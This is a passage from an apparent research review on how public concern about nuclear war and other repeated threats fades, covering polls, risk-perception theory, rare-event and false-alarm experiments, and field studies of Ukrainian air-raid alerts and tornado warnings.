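Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and put its nuclear forces on high alert three days later. In an AP-NORC poll that March, close to half of Americans were very concerned that Russia would target the United States with nuclear weapons, and another three in ten were somewhat concerned. This was a closed question about a threat then in the headlines, so it measures concern at its peak and can't be compared with the 2% of 1969.

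### Near-even odds and little thought

Nuclear war ranks low on open questions, but people's answers about its likelihood do not suggest that they consider it very unlikely. *The perceived threat of nuclear war, salience and open questions* (Schuman, Ludwig and Krosnick, 1986) examines the difference between seeing a threat and having it in mind, and later researchers cite it as evidence that people did not report thinking about nuclear war. The wording of the open question explains part of the low ranking, but Yeager and colleagues found in a 2009 experiment that asking about the world's future did little to increase mentions of nuclear weapons. They suggest that pollsters ask both the usual question and one about future problems.

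The clearest recent evidence comes from *Understanding Americans' Perceptions of Nuclear Weapons Risk and Subsequent Behavior* (Lytle and Karl, 2020), which reports online surveys of 2,050 American adults in the spring of 2018 and another 1,479 that summer. Respondents used a slider from 0 to 100 to estimate the chance that a nuclear attack would affect them during their lifetime. The average was 44 both times, which is close to what people said during the Cold War, although the questions differ.

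| Study | What people estimated | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| National survey, 1954 | The chance of another world war, which most expected to be nuclear | About 50% |
| Pittsburgh, published 1983 | The chance of a nuclear war in their lifetime | About 33% |
| Chicago, published 1983 | The chance of a nuclear war | About 50% |
| Two national surveys, 2018 | The chance of being affected by a nuclear attack in their lifetime | 44% |

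Lytle and Karl also asked how much effort people had devoted to thinking about a possible nuclear attack and ways to prepare for one. In the spring survey, 23% said none at all and 29% said a little. Together these groups are only a small majority, so the paper's statement that most people do not think about the risk is slightly too strong. The question also combines thinking about an attack with thinking about how to prepare, so someone who often thinks about nuclear war but sees no point in preparing has no good way to answer.

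It would be a mistake to read 44% as a firm belief. The most common answer was exactly 50, which the slider labeled "equally likely as unlikely", and people often choose that number when they have no idea. The answers by age give another reason for doubt. If someone expects to live *n* more years and puts the lifetime chance at *P*, a constant yearly risk would have to be

$$1-(1-P)^{1/n}$$

The estimates below for three ages come from the statistical model in Lytle and Karl, and the remaining years are rough American life expectancies.

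| Age | Estimated lifetime chance | Years left | Implied yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 50% | 60 | 1.1% |
| 43 | 44% | 38 | 1.5% |
| 80 | 33% | 9 | 4.4% |

Taken literally, the answers imply that 80-year-olds think each year is about four times as dangerous as 18-year-olds do. More likely, few people did anything like this calculation, and a number between 33 and 50 means "it could happen." If so, it is less puzzling that they don't think about nuclear war much.

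People who gave higher odds also reported more thought, even after Lytle and Karl allowed for age, education and use of the news. In their model, someone who answered 100 scored almost half the length of the five-point effort scale above someone who answered 0. But average reported effort also rose slightly from one survey to the next, from 2.54 to 2.71, while the average estimate of the risk hardly changed. President Trump met the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un in Singapore between the two surveys. The summit is a plausible explanation for the rise, but the difference is small and the surveys questioned different people.

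### A fading scare in Italy

Few researchers have followed the same people while a nuclear scare faded. In *Apocalypse now or later?*, Lauriola, Di Cicco and Savadori (2024) surveyed 397 Italians in mid-March, mid-May and mid-July 2022, with 383 still taking part in July. Three questions measured worry, for example by asking how afraid people were of "a nuclear third world war", and three measured how probable they thought one was. The researchers also counted words associated with eight emotions in headlines about the war in Ukraine that 22 Italian newspapers published in the 15 days before each survey.

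Lauriola and colleagues found 921 headlines in March, 355 in May and 127 in July. Words of fear were about half as common by May as in March, and did not decline further by July. Worry also fell steeply by May, then fell by a smaller amount by July. The perceived probability of a nuclear war fell at a steady pace from March to July. The researchers conclude that worry tracked the emotional tone of the news, while perceived probability tracked its volume.

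The second comparison depends on whether the decline is measured in percentages or in numbers of headlines. Headlines fell by about 60% in each interval, which makes a straight line on the researchers' logarithmic scale. The number of headlines fell by 566 and then by 228, which looks more like the curve for worry. With only three dates, almost any two measures that fell during those months will appear to match.

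The study also doesn't show that the news caused the change. Russian and Western officials were also making fewer nuclear threats by the summer, so Italians may have been responding to that decline, or learning from the months that passed without an escalation. The participants were young, with an average age of 28, and nobody had surveyed them before the invasion, so the study can't show how far their fears were from normal.

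One finding does separate concern from attention. Italian searches for "nuclear war" peaked on the day of the invasion, halved by mid-March and returned to their earlier level by July. But when the researchers asked Italians how thinking about nuclear war made them feel, the answers stayed strongly negative and softened only slightly.

### Dread and unknown risk

Psychologists have a theory about why some dangers produce such strong feelings. Beginning in the late 1970s, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear weapons, on qualities such as how controllable, how familiar and how deadly they were. Many of the ratings rose and fell together. Slovic used factor analysis, a method that looks for a few underlying scales that can reproduce most of the ratings, and found that two did most of the work:

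$$r_{hk}\approx a_k D_h+b_k U_h$$

Here *r* is the average rating of hazard *h* on quality *k*, expressed as a distance from the average hazard. *D* is the hazard's score for dread and *U* is its score for being unknown, while *a* and *b* show how closely each quality is tied to *D* and *U*. A hazard scores high on dread if people see it as uncontrollable, fatal and able to kill many people at once. It scores high on the unknown factor if it seems new, invisible, poorly understood or slow to cause harm.

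Slovic's volunteers, who judged hazards from a list, dreaded nuclear war most, as Lauriola and colleagues note, and dread was the best predictor of how risky they judged a hazard overall. This helps to explain the high levels of concern about nuclear war in closed polls. It is much weaker evidence of salience, because with a list nobody had to think of nuclear war unprompted.

The unknown factor might help explain why attention fades, since a danger can become familiar while remaining just as deadly. Bernard Baruch, who presented the first American plan for international control of atomic energy, warned in 1946 that time "habituates us to existing conditions". To test his idea, researchers would have to ask people to rate nuclear war in the same way over many years and see whether its unknown score fell while its dread score stayed high.

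### Does anyone repress the fear?

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton had a more dramatic explanation. He interviewed survivors of Hiroshima and concluded that they had carried on by shutting down their feelings, a process he called psychic numbing. In the 1960s he extended the idea to everyone who lives under the threat of nuclear war. People normally take comfort in the thought that their children or their work will outlast them, Lifton argued, and a war that could end history removes that comfort. They therefore deaden their response to what they know, although the fear remains underneath. (Slovic later used the same phrase for something different, the way that sympathy fails to grow as the number of victims rises.)

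Some survey findings fit this theory. When interviewers in Pittsburgh asked people to describe a nuclear war, the answers contained about twice as much abstract content as concrete content, and more about ruined buildings than about suffering people. Hiroshima survivors talk almost entirely about the suffering. But someone who has never seen a nuclear explosion would probably describe a nuclear war in general terms even without numbing.

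Other findings fit the theory less well. People readily report fear, terror and worry when an interviewer asks what emotions come to mind. Boyer also objects that the theory, which describes a permanent feature of the mind, cannot explain why Americans marched against the bomb in 1960, ignored it in 1970 and marched again in 1982.

Lytle and Karl came closest to measuring avoidance. They asked people whether they agreed with statements such as "I prefer to ignore the idea that a nuclear attack could occur." The average score was slightly below the middle of the scale. People with higher scores reported thinking about the risk no less than others did, but they were less likely to click on links to more information. The scale also included the statement that "there is not much I could do to save my own life" in an attack, which a person could accept calmly.

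Fiske thinks researchers may see repression because they are so worried themselves. She compares the average American to a friend who has a one-in-three chance of dying from cancer. The friend believes she can't change the odds, seldom thinks about them and goes on with her life. Some people call the friend brave, and others say she is in denial.

Activists differ from other people mainly in that they think about nuclear war more often, though still for only several minutes a day, and believe that citizens can prevent it. This suggests that many people stay inactive because they see nothing useful to do, as the theory of rational inattention would predict.

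Surveys can't rule out numbing, because a numbed person and an indifferent one would give the same answers. In 1986 Fiske wrote that the necessary research, in-depth interviews with a representative sample, apparently had not yet been done. Until someone does it, there is little reason to assume that people who say they rarely think about nuclear war are secretly terrified.

### The Doomsday Clock

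The Doomsday Clock is the best-known repeated warning about nuclear war. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* first printed the clock on its cover in 1947, with midnight standing for catastrophe, and has moved the hands whenever its experts thought the danger had changed.

| Year | Time to midnight | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 7 minutes | The Clock first appears |
| 1953 | 2 minutes | The superpowers have tested hydrogen bombs |
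| 1963 | 12 minutes | The test ban treaty |
| 1984 | 3 minutes | American-Soviet talks have broken down |
| 1991 | 17 minutes | The Cold War ends |
| 2018 | 2 minutes | Nuclear tensions and climate change |
| 2020 | 100 seconds | The same dangers, and weaker international institutions |
| 2023 | 90 seconds | The war in Ukraine |
| 2025 | 89 seconds | Little progress on any of these dangers |
| 2026 | 85 seconds | The closest setting so far |

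For much of this time, the Clock and public fear moved in the same direction. After 1963 and after 1991, the *Bulletin* set the Clock further from midnight and public fear fell. In the early 1980s, it set the Clock closer to midnight and public fear rose. Neither necessarily influenced the other, because the scientists and the public were following the same news. The Clock stood at seven minutes to midnight throughout the Cuban missile crisis because the *Bulletin* did not reset it during those two weeks.

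There is very little evidence that the Doomsday Clock changes anyone's mind. Lytle and Karl mention its 2018 setting as a sign of expert worry but did not test whether their respondents had heard of it. They ran their first survey three months after the Clock reached its closest point to midnight since 1953, and respondents' average estimate of nuclear risk was still in the range that researchers had found during the Cold War. If the announcement had any effect, it was probably small or brief. A better test would question people just before and just after a new setting, or show the Clock to a random half of a sample.

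Without such a test, nobody can say whether the public has become habituated to the Clock, but it has two weaknesses as a signal. The hands have been so close to midnight since 2018 that a further move amounts to a few seconds, and few people could say how much more danger four seconds represents. The *Bulletin* has also counted climate change and new technologies since 2007, so the public can no longer infer from a change that nuclear war in particular has become more likely.

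### Was the alarm justified?

The American political scientist John Mueller (2026) thinks that the danger deserved less attention than it got, contrary to the assumption so far that it deserved more. In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, a post from September 2026, he lists failed prophecies from the past century. After the First World War, a British prime minister expected the next war to wipe out European civilization. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau wrote that the world was moving "ineluctably" toward a nuclear war and that nothing could be done to prevent it. Three years later, a best-selling book included a warning that people would soon have to choose between extinction and abolishing nuclear weapons.

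The Cold War ended with little fighting, and the people Mueller calls alarmists moved on to worrying about Japan, China and terrorism, and then AI. He thinks they have become more careful. For example, someone who gives AI a 10% chance of wiping out humanity within a decade can claim to have been 90% right if humanity survives.

The argument works well against Morgenthau, who claimed certainty, but is weaker against people who thought nuclear war was merely possible each year. The 77 years since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949 have passed without a nuclear war. If the risk had been 5% a year, the chance of that would have been about 2%. At 1% a year, it would have been 46%, so the outcome would not be surprising. But a 1% annual risk still means roughly a 54% chance of a nuclear war over that period, so fearing one would have been reasonable.

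Mueller also quotes with approval a *New York Times* editorial: "Human society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to." But societies usually decide to restrain something because enough people are alarmed about it. The campaign against nuclear testing raised public opposition to the tests before governments agreed to limit them. If alarm helped prevent a disaster, the absence of the disaster is poor evidence that the alarm was a mistake. A weakness of this defense is that alarmists can use it whatever happens.

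Near misses provide more direct evidence. During the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges to make a Soviet submarine surface. Their crews didn't know it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain wanted to fire it, and a fellow officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In November 1979 a training program made American warning screens show a massive Soviet attack. In September 1983 Soviet satellites signaled incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm before he could be sure. In January 1995 Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible attack, and the alert reached President Boris Yeltsin.

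How much these incidents should worry anyone depends on how close each came to causing a war. If each of the four had a 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would have was

$$1-(1-0.1)^4\approx 34\%$$

If the chance was 0.1% for each incident, the total is only 0.4%. A skeptic can point out that several people and checks stood between each mistake and a launch, and that these safeguards worked every time. Others reply that in 1962 and 1983 much seems to have depended on which officer was present. Nobody can rerun the incidents to find out, but they make it hard to argue that the risk was negligible.

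The dates give some support to the public's judgment. Two of the four incidents happened between 1979 and 1983, just as fear was returning, so people who worried about tension between the superpowers were responding to a real danger. But they did not have the full record. Petrov's story became public only in the 1990s. Arkhipov's became widely known around 2002, so the Americans who stopped worrying in 1964 did not know about the torpedo.

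## Laboratory experiments on rare events, near misses and false alarms

Americans who stopped worrying about nuclear war in 1964 had lived with nuclear weapons for less than twenty years, and nobody could tell them the true odds of a war. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the odds, so researchers can test how well people learn about a danger from experience.

### Learning the odds from experience

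*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) describes an experiment in which 100 students in Israel faced choices such as a sure loss of 3 points or a 10% chance of losing 32. Half the students read the odds, while the other half saw two buttons, one for each option, and each click drew one outcome at random from that option. They could click as often as they liked before making the one choice that counted for money, at 2 cents a point.

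Of the 25 students who read the odds of this gamble, 36% took it, compared with 72% of the 25 who sampled it. The gap averaged 36 percentage points over six such problems, always in the direction expected if people who learn from experience give rare outcomes too little weight. People who read the odds usually choose as if rare outcomes were more likely than they are.

Much of the gap comes from small samples. The typical student drew about seven times from each option, which is too few to learn much about a rare outcome. Suppose an outcome has a 1% chance on each draw. The chance of never seeing it in 20 draws is

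$$0.99^{20}\approx 0.82$$

If an outcome has a 1% chance of occurring on each draw, about 82% of people who draw 20 times have no sign that it exists. Most of the others see it once, which makes it look like a 5% risk. The group's experience is accurate on average, but most of its members will be too relaxed and a minority will be too afraid. A person needs 69 draws, which is most of a lifetime at one draw a year, to have an even chance of seeing the outcome at all.

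Hertwig and colleagues' results can be split by how often the students had seen the rare outcome, but only for four of the six problems. In the other two, hardly anyone saw it as often as expected.

| Option with the rare outcome | Chose it after reading the odds | Chose it after seeing the outcome less often than expected | Chose it after seeing the outcome at least as often as expected |
|---|---|---|---|
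| 10% chance of losing 32 | 36% | 12 of 12 | 6 of 13 |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 64% | 6 of 18 | 5 of 7 |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | 48% | 1 of 19 | 4 of 6 |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 64% | 1 of 19 | 2 of 6 |

Fox and Hadar argued in 2006 that the gap is due to sampling error of this kind, and so is weak evidence about how people think. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that people give rare events too little weight even after accounting for sampling error. The table mostly supports Fox and Hadar. In three of the four problems, students who had seen the rare outcome often enough made choices much closer to those of the students who read the odds, although very few students had seen it that often.

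The students may also have given more weight to recent draws. The later half of a student's draws predicted 75% of the final choices, while the earlier half predicted only 59%. A rare event is seldom recent, so even someone who has seen it may give it less weight after a period without another.

Quiet spells may matter less if people know the odds and know that they are fixed, though nobody can guarantee this to the public about nuclear war or AI. Kunreuther and Pauly (2015), in *Insurance Decision-Making For Rare Events*, ran an online experiment in which people decided over several periods whether to insure against a hurricane. They told everyone the probability and size of the loss and said that neither would change. About 63% of people behaved consistently with expected utility theory. Under that theory, a person weighs each outcome by its probability, so a calm year is no reason to drop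 insurance.

### When a near miss reassures

People who live with a hazard also experience near misses, events that could have been disasters but by luck were not. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, argue that managers tend to count near misses as successes. Their experiments included decisions about operating a simulated Mars rover. In one experiment, all participants saw the same data on failures, but only some also read a paragraph about near misses. Those who read it were more willing to take the risky option.

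The same thing happened with more familiar dangers. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, tested members of the public and professional risk experts. According to Newswise's *disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, the experts as well as the public took fewer precautions against a flood or hurricane after a near miss.

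How people interpret a near miss can reverse its effect on their later decisions. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied both effects in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*. If a hurricane weakens just before it reaches a city, residents can see it as a disaster that did not happen, which suggests that the city is resilient, or as a disaster that almost happened, which suggests that the city is vulnerable. In Dillon's *Close encounters*, the first interpretation made people less likely to prepare for the next storm, while information about the harm the earlier storm nearly caused made them more likely to prepare.

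Dillon thinks that near misses change how dangerous people feel the event would be, but not how likely they think it is. If that is right, the effect differs from learning from periods when nothing happens, and a pollster who asked only about likelihood would miss it.

In these experiments, feeling safer after a near miss is usually a mistake, because luck decided the outcome. Outside the laboratory, a near miss can carry real information, some of it alarming and some reassuring. Suppose an official thinks that the yearly chance of a dangerous incident is either 10% or 1%, and that safeguards fail in either 50% or 1% of incidents, with both values equally likely in each case. The expected yearly risk of disaster is then 5.5% × 25.5%, or about 1.4%.

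Then an incident occurs and the safeguards hold. By Bayes' rule, the expected chance of an incident rises to 9.2% a year, but the expected failure rate falls to 17.4%. The risk of disaster is now about 1.6%, hardly different from before. If the official had already known how often incidents happen, she would have learned only about the safeguards, and the risk would fall to about 1.0%. If she had already known how often luck or the safeguards fail, she would have learned only that incidents are common, and the risk would rise to about 2.3%. People who disagree about what the Petrov incident showed may have been unsure about different things to begin with.

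Even when a near miss alarms people, the alarm may not last. Dillon, Tinsley and Burns (2014) combined a field study with two laboratory studies of terrorist attacks that nearly succeeded. People's concern rose and then declined over time, much as it does after real attacks. CREATE's project summary, *The Perception of Terrorist Events to Improve Risk Communication*, therefore says that stressing vulnerability encourages precautions "at least initially".

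### False alarms and icy roads

Someone who issues a false alarm can lose credibility. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied this in the 1980s by threatening volunteers with painful electric shocks and then canceling them. Each false alarm made the warnings less believable, according to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*. When earlier false alarms weaken people's response to a warning, researchers call it the cry-wolf effect.

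*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) describes a more recent test in which students made decisions for a company that salts roads in winter. The full details are in LeClerc's 2014 dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, which analyzes data from 354 students. On each of 60 nights, the students saw a temperature forecast and decided whether to salt. Salting cost $1,000 of play money, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000. Under the cost-loss rule, salting was therefore the better choice whenever the chance of freezing was above 20%.

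Most students also got advice from a computer. LeClerc varied how high the chance of freezing had to be before the computer recommended salt. A higher threshold produced fewer false alarms but missed more of the 18 freezing nights.

| Threshold for advising salt | Nights with that advice | False-alarm ratio | Freezing nights missed | Trust (1 to 6) | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 68% | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
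| 20% | 45 | 64% | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 60% | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 53% | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

A compliance score of 1 means that students agreed with the advice no more often than students who had never seen it. Trust was highest where false alarms were rarest, and the top and bottom rows differ by almost half a standard deviation. A press summary, InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, calls the effect moderate. But a forecaster could make little use of it. When LeClerc compared the 20% and 30% thresholds among students who got only advice, trust, compliance and decision quality did not differ significantly.

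Telling students the probability of freezing worked better. It reduced the average expected cost of a night from $1,052 to $1,002 and raised both trust and compliance. These students still did no better than if they had salted every night, which would have cost $1,000. Perfect use of the forecasts would have cost $920.

Seeing a probability sometimes discouraged students from taking worthwhile precautions. In LeClerc's earlier experiments, salting was worth the expense when the chance of freezing was above 17%. But when the chance was between about 17% and 23%, students who saw the probability salted less than students who saw only a temperature, apparently because a number like 20% sounded too low to bother with. This matters for catastrophes because warnings about them often involve much lower numbers. LeClerc suggests telling people how far the odds are above normal, but notes that in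 medicine such comparisons have also made people overcautious.

### Too many alarms or too few

The road-salting experiment changed false alarms and missed freezes together, so its results don't show which of them affected the students. *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023) tested the two separately with 2,000 people in the United Kingdom. In each of ten imaginary seasons, participants had 500 points, worth £5, and would lose them all if the season was extreme. After seeing a forecast, they said how much they would pay for full protection.

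For the first nine seasons, one group got accurate forecasts, one got forecasts with too many warnings, and one got forecasts with too few. In the tenth season every group got an accurate forecast, so any difference between them had to come from the first nine.

| Forecasts in the first nine seasons | Average offer after a warning | Average offer without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 330 points | 170 points |
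| Too many warnings | 305 points | 170 points |
| Too few warnings | 349 points | 202 points |

The cry-wolf effect was 25 points, or about 8%. That is a fifth of a standard deviation, which psychologists consider small. The forecast probability mattered more, and even people who had heard many false alarms offered more when that probability was higher.

They could also reasonably have reacted more strongly. The warnings in their group put the chance of an extreme season at about 70% on average, but an extreme season followed only about 42% of them. Someone who cared only about average winnings and fully corrected for this would have cut their offer by roughly 140 points. Nobody could be sure how much to correct after seven or eight warnings, but judging by these numbers, the participants lost less trust in the warnings than the villagers in the fable did.

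Hembach-Stunden and colleagues found that false alarms in the first three seasons reduced the final offer about as much as those in the last three. They conclude that lost trust in a warning does not return. The experiment is weak evidence for that, because the forecasts stayed bad until the ninth season and the effect of a long run of accurate warnings was never tested. The result is evidence against simple habituation, in which recent alarms should matter most.

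Missed alarms made people more cautious whether or not they got a warning. In the road-salting experiment, compliance fell when the computer missed most of the freezing nights, but that doesn't necessarily mean the students took less care. LeClerc's measure also counted following advice not to salt, so students who stopped believing the all-clear and salted anyway would have lowered the score even though they were being more careful, like the British participants.

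The participants in both experiments had no particular need for forecasts. *Weathering Climate Change* (Surendra, Cole and Harigaya, 2025) reports a similar experiment with farmers, who also considered a forecast less accurate after false alarms.

### Larger numbers of deaths

Even a very large potential death toll may not hold people's attention, since some experiments suggest that the number of lives at stake has little effect on how much people care. In the early 1990s the economist William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to keep 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from dying in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. But the survey also told people that even the largest number was only about 2% of the bird population, so they had some reason to see all three as small.

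In 1997, David Fetherstonhaugh, Paul Slovic and colleagues tested how people value human lives. Participants saw more value in saving 4,500 refugees in a camp of 11,000 than in a camp of 250,000. In another task, they said how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve funding. The median answer was 9,000 when 15,000 people were at risk and 100,000 when 290,000 were. People seem to judge partly by the proportion saved, and so to give each life less weight in a larger disaster.

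The claim that people are completely indifferent to numbers has weak support. In 1997 the economist Richard Carson reviewed surveys like the one about birds and found that people in most of them offered more for larger benefits. A related finding, that one named victim attracts more help than statistics about many, has even weaker support. In 2007 Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic reported average gifts of $2.38 for a named girl and $1.14 for millions of hungry people. Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated the experiment with about 1,000 people in 2023 and found no difference.

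The safest reading is that concern grows with the number of deaths, but much more slowly. None of these experiments tested reactions to the death of most of humanity, where there would be no larger population to compare the victims with.

### From ten minutes to several decades

Participants in the British experiment spent about ten minutes on their ten seasons. Random assignment makes it fairly certain that false alarms caused the lower offers, which is hard to establish with real disasters. But ten minutes is too short for people to forget, officials to retire, or a generation to grow up without memory of the last scare.

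The dangers in these experiments were also much more common than catastrophes. Hertwig and colleagues called anything with a chance of 20% or less rare, the roads froze on 18 nights out of 60, and half of the British seasons were extreme. Researchers choose such high rates because otherwise most participants would see nothing happen. With a yearly risk of 1%, about 90% of people would go through ten seasons without a disaster, so even an excellent warning system would have nothing to predict.

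Low stakes could bias the results either way. A student who ignores a warning loses only a few cents or some play money, so she may try ignoring it when she would not if her life were at risk. But real precautions such as evacuation are far more burdensome than a click in an experiment, so people have more reason to look for an excuse not to take them.

A false alarm is also easier to recognize in the laboratory, because the computer shows after each season whether the warning came true. If a scientist warns that AI could cause a catastrophe within thirty years, a quiet year does not show that the scientist was wrong, but people who already disagreed may count the warning as false long before the thirty years are up.

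Perhaps the largest difference is that participants had to pay attention. They read every forecast, had nothing else to decide, and could not go on to the next season without responding. The experiments therefore measure how people respond to warnings they have noticed. They cannot measure crowding out, because no other news, such as a war or an election, competed with the forecasts of icy roads for participants' attention.

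## Field studies of people living under repeated alarms

People who hear an air-raid siren can ignore it, unlike laboratory volunteers, who have to read every warning. In *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023) measured how people reacted to 3,256 air-raid alerts between March and September 2022. They used anonymous location records from about 17 million mobile devices, roughly 60% of those in Ukraine.

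The alerts reached people through sirens, social media and a phone app that sounded even when the phone was on silent. The app gave only the place, the start and end of the alert, and the type of attack. It did not record users' locations, so an alert could not change which phones appeared in the data.

### How Ukrainians responded to alerts

Van Dijcke and colleagues compared how far devices moved in each minute, from ten minutes before an alert to thirty minutes after it:

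$$M_{it}=\delta_t+\varepsilon_{it},\qquad t=-10,\dots,30$$

Here *M* is the distance that device *i* moved in minute *t*, counted from the alert, *δ* is the average distance for that minute, and *ε* is the part specific to the device. Civilians can't predict the minute when the military will detect a missile, so their movements just before an alert are a good guide to how they would have moved without it. Movement was steady for the ten minutes before an alert and then rose sharply, which is strong evidence that the alerts caused the rise.

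People responded strongly to alerts from March to June and much less from July to September. In the spring, their phones moved downward after alerts as they went into basements and metro stations, but by late summer the average change in altitude was about zero. Finding shelter closer by therefore probably doesn't explain the weaker response, since phones would still have moved downward.

The response fell just as much among devices at least 100 meters from home and among devices already on the move. This is evidence against another possible explanation for the decline, that people stayed indoors and followed the "rule of two walls" by sheltering in a room with at least two walls between them and the street. The moving devices are the better test, because a person away from home may still be inside an office.

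### Better judgment or fatigue?

Ukrainians' response to alerts fell about as much where false alarms were rare as where they were common. Van Dijcke and colleagues found this by counting, for each alert, how many alerts in the same area had been false alarms over the previous 14 days, then repeating the count for 7 and 3 days. If people had learned which alerts to ignore, those who got accurate alerts should have kept responding, so the researchers reject that explanation for the decline.

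Van Dijcke and colleagues then compared places by how long people had spent under alert in the previous three weeks. In March and April, time under alert made no difference to how people responded. Later, the response fell further in places with more time under alert. They call this alert fatigue. It is close to what habituation predicts, since people responded less even to accurate signals.

However, the test of accuracy leaves out what people learn about their own risk. An alert covers a whole city or region, so nearly everyone under it is unhurt even when missiles arrive. Someone who has sat through fifty accurate alerts may conclude that the alerts are reliable but that her own chance of being hit is small. The phone data can't separate this from fatigue, or show whether people had become less frightened or just more tired of the disruption. After three weeks of long alerts, another hour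 in a cellar means more lost sleep or wages, and a person who is as afraid as ever may stay in bed.

Two further results suggest that people still responded when the danger seemed greater. Around national holidays such as Independence Day, the government also issued nationwide warnings based on intelligence about Russian plans. On those days, people responded about 50% more to ordinary alerts than to similar alerts on other days in the same period. A new kind of signal should revive a habituated response, but these warnings also contained new information, so a person judging the risk carefully would have reacted too. People responded about twice as strongly at the front line as 275 kilometers away from it, although the threshold for an alert was the same throughout each region.

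A study of wildfire alerts in Chile shows how easily another cause can be mistaken for fatigue. *Behavioral response to mobile phone evacuation alerts* (Elejalde, Naushirvanov and colleagues, 2025) used network data from 580,000 devices during the fires that killed 137 people around Valparaíso in February 2024. After the first alert, the average number of phones connected to a tower in the warned area fell 80%, from 658 to 132. The 658 was a peak about 50% above normal, so the drop from the normal level was closer to 70%. The first alert of the following day had no visible effect on the overall average.

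Elejalde and colleagues raise the possibility of alert fatigue, but a repeated evacuation order can't move people who have already left, and others may have had nowhere to go. Repetition alone also doesn't explain the difference they found by income. After the second day's alerts, connections fell to about 40% below normal in high-income areas but showed no noticeable change in low-income areas, though both groups had received alerts the day before.

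### Casualties avoided and avoidable

The fading response to alerts in Ukraine probably led to more deaths. Van Dijcke and colleagues estimate that if nobody had moved after an alert, there would have been 1,617 more civilian casualties, equal to 45% of the actual total. If people would have taken some shelter even without alerts, about as much as they did in late summer, the estimate falls to 1,269, or 35%.

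The paper's introduction describes the same figures as shares of "potential" casualties, which is a different quantity. Suppose 100 people were hurt and the response to alerts spared another 45. Without the response, 145 would have been hurt, so the 45 spared are 31% of potential casualties. By the same calculation, the lower estimate becomes 26%.

The second estimate is that people could have avoided a further 8 to 15% of observed casualties if they had kept moving after alerts as much as they did in the first two months. In the abstract, this percentage covers only casualties in the later part of the period.

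Both estimates depend on a pattern from the early months, when there were fewer casualties after alerts that led more people to move. The timing of alerts may be close to random, but the amount of movement after them is not. Heavy shelling could keep people where they were and also kill more of them, which would make movement look more protective than it was. The evidence that people responded less over time is therefore much stronger than the evidence for how many deaths resulted.

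### The return to the Kyiv metro

The alerts continued for years after the study ended. Save the Children's *Children anxious, fearful after 4000 hours of air raid alarms* reports that by early 2026 Ukrainians had lived through an average of 4,000 hours of them, and people in the Kyiv region and near the front through 7,000. The higher figure is about a fifth of all the hours in four years. If habituation simply built up with each alert, hardly anyone in Kyiv would still have been going to a shelter.

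More people sheltered in Kyiv's metro as Russian attacks grew much heavier. Reuters' *Sleepless in Kyiv* (2025) reports 165,000 visits to the city's metro stations during the nights of June 2025, up from 65,000 in May and about five times the number in June 2024. Meduza's *52,000 Kyiv residents sheltered in the subway during Russia’s strike* (2026) reports that some 52,500 people sheltered there on the night of July 2, 2026, which the metro operator called the highest figure in recent years of the war. President Zelensky had warned the day before that Russia was preparing a mass strike. Euromaidan Press' *Record 52,500 people sheltered in Kyiv metro during Russia’s overnight attack* attributes the turnout to both his warning and the scale of the attack.

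Even 52,500 people is less than 2% of a city of about three million, although many others shelter elsewhere. Reuters' *After narrow escape, air raid sirens spark panic for a Kyiv child* (2026) describes some Ukrainians who rush to shelter and others who ignore the sirens out of fatigue. Some in the second group may be choosing which alerts to act on. In AlphaGalileo's *The Soundscape of War Shapes the Daily Lives of Ukrainians*, a researcher says that alert apps let people decide when not to react, and that many value this choice.

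People can also shelter more often even as the alarms frighten them less. A boy named Emil, whom Reuters met in a Kyiv metro station in 2025, used to shake and cry when the alert sounded. He had since grown used to it and would calmly say, "Mum, we should go." His mother was by then taking him to the metro two or three times a week, up from about once a month. Measuring only his distress would lead a psychologist to the opposite conclusion about habituation from measuring only how often he sheltered.

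### The dispute over tornado warnings

False alarms made little difference to the decline in Ukraine, but American researchers have argued for years about whether they matter for tornadoes. The National Weather Service counts a tornado warning as false if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force. By that definition about three in four are false, so if there is a cry-wolf effect outside the laboratory, it should be visible in how people respond to tornado warnings.

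Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared false-alarm ratios with casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher ratio. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio raised expected deaths by 12 to 29% and injuries by 14 to 32%. These effects are large, and the casualty data don't depend on people's memories, but they don't show whether the victims had ignored a warning. Places where tornadoes are hard to forecast may also be more dangerous for reasons the statistical model didn't include.

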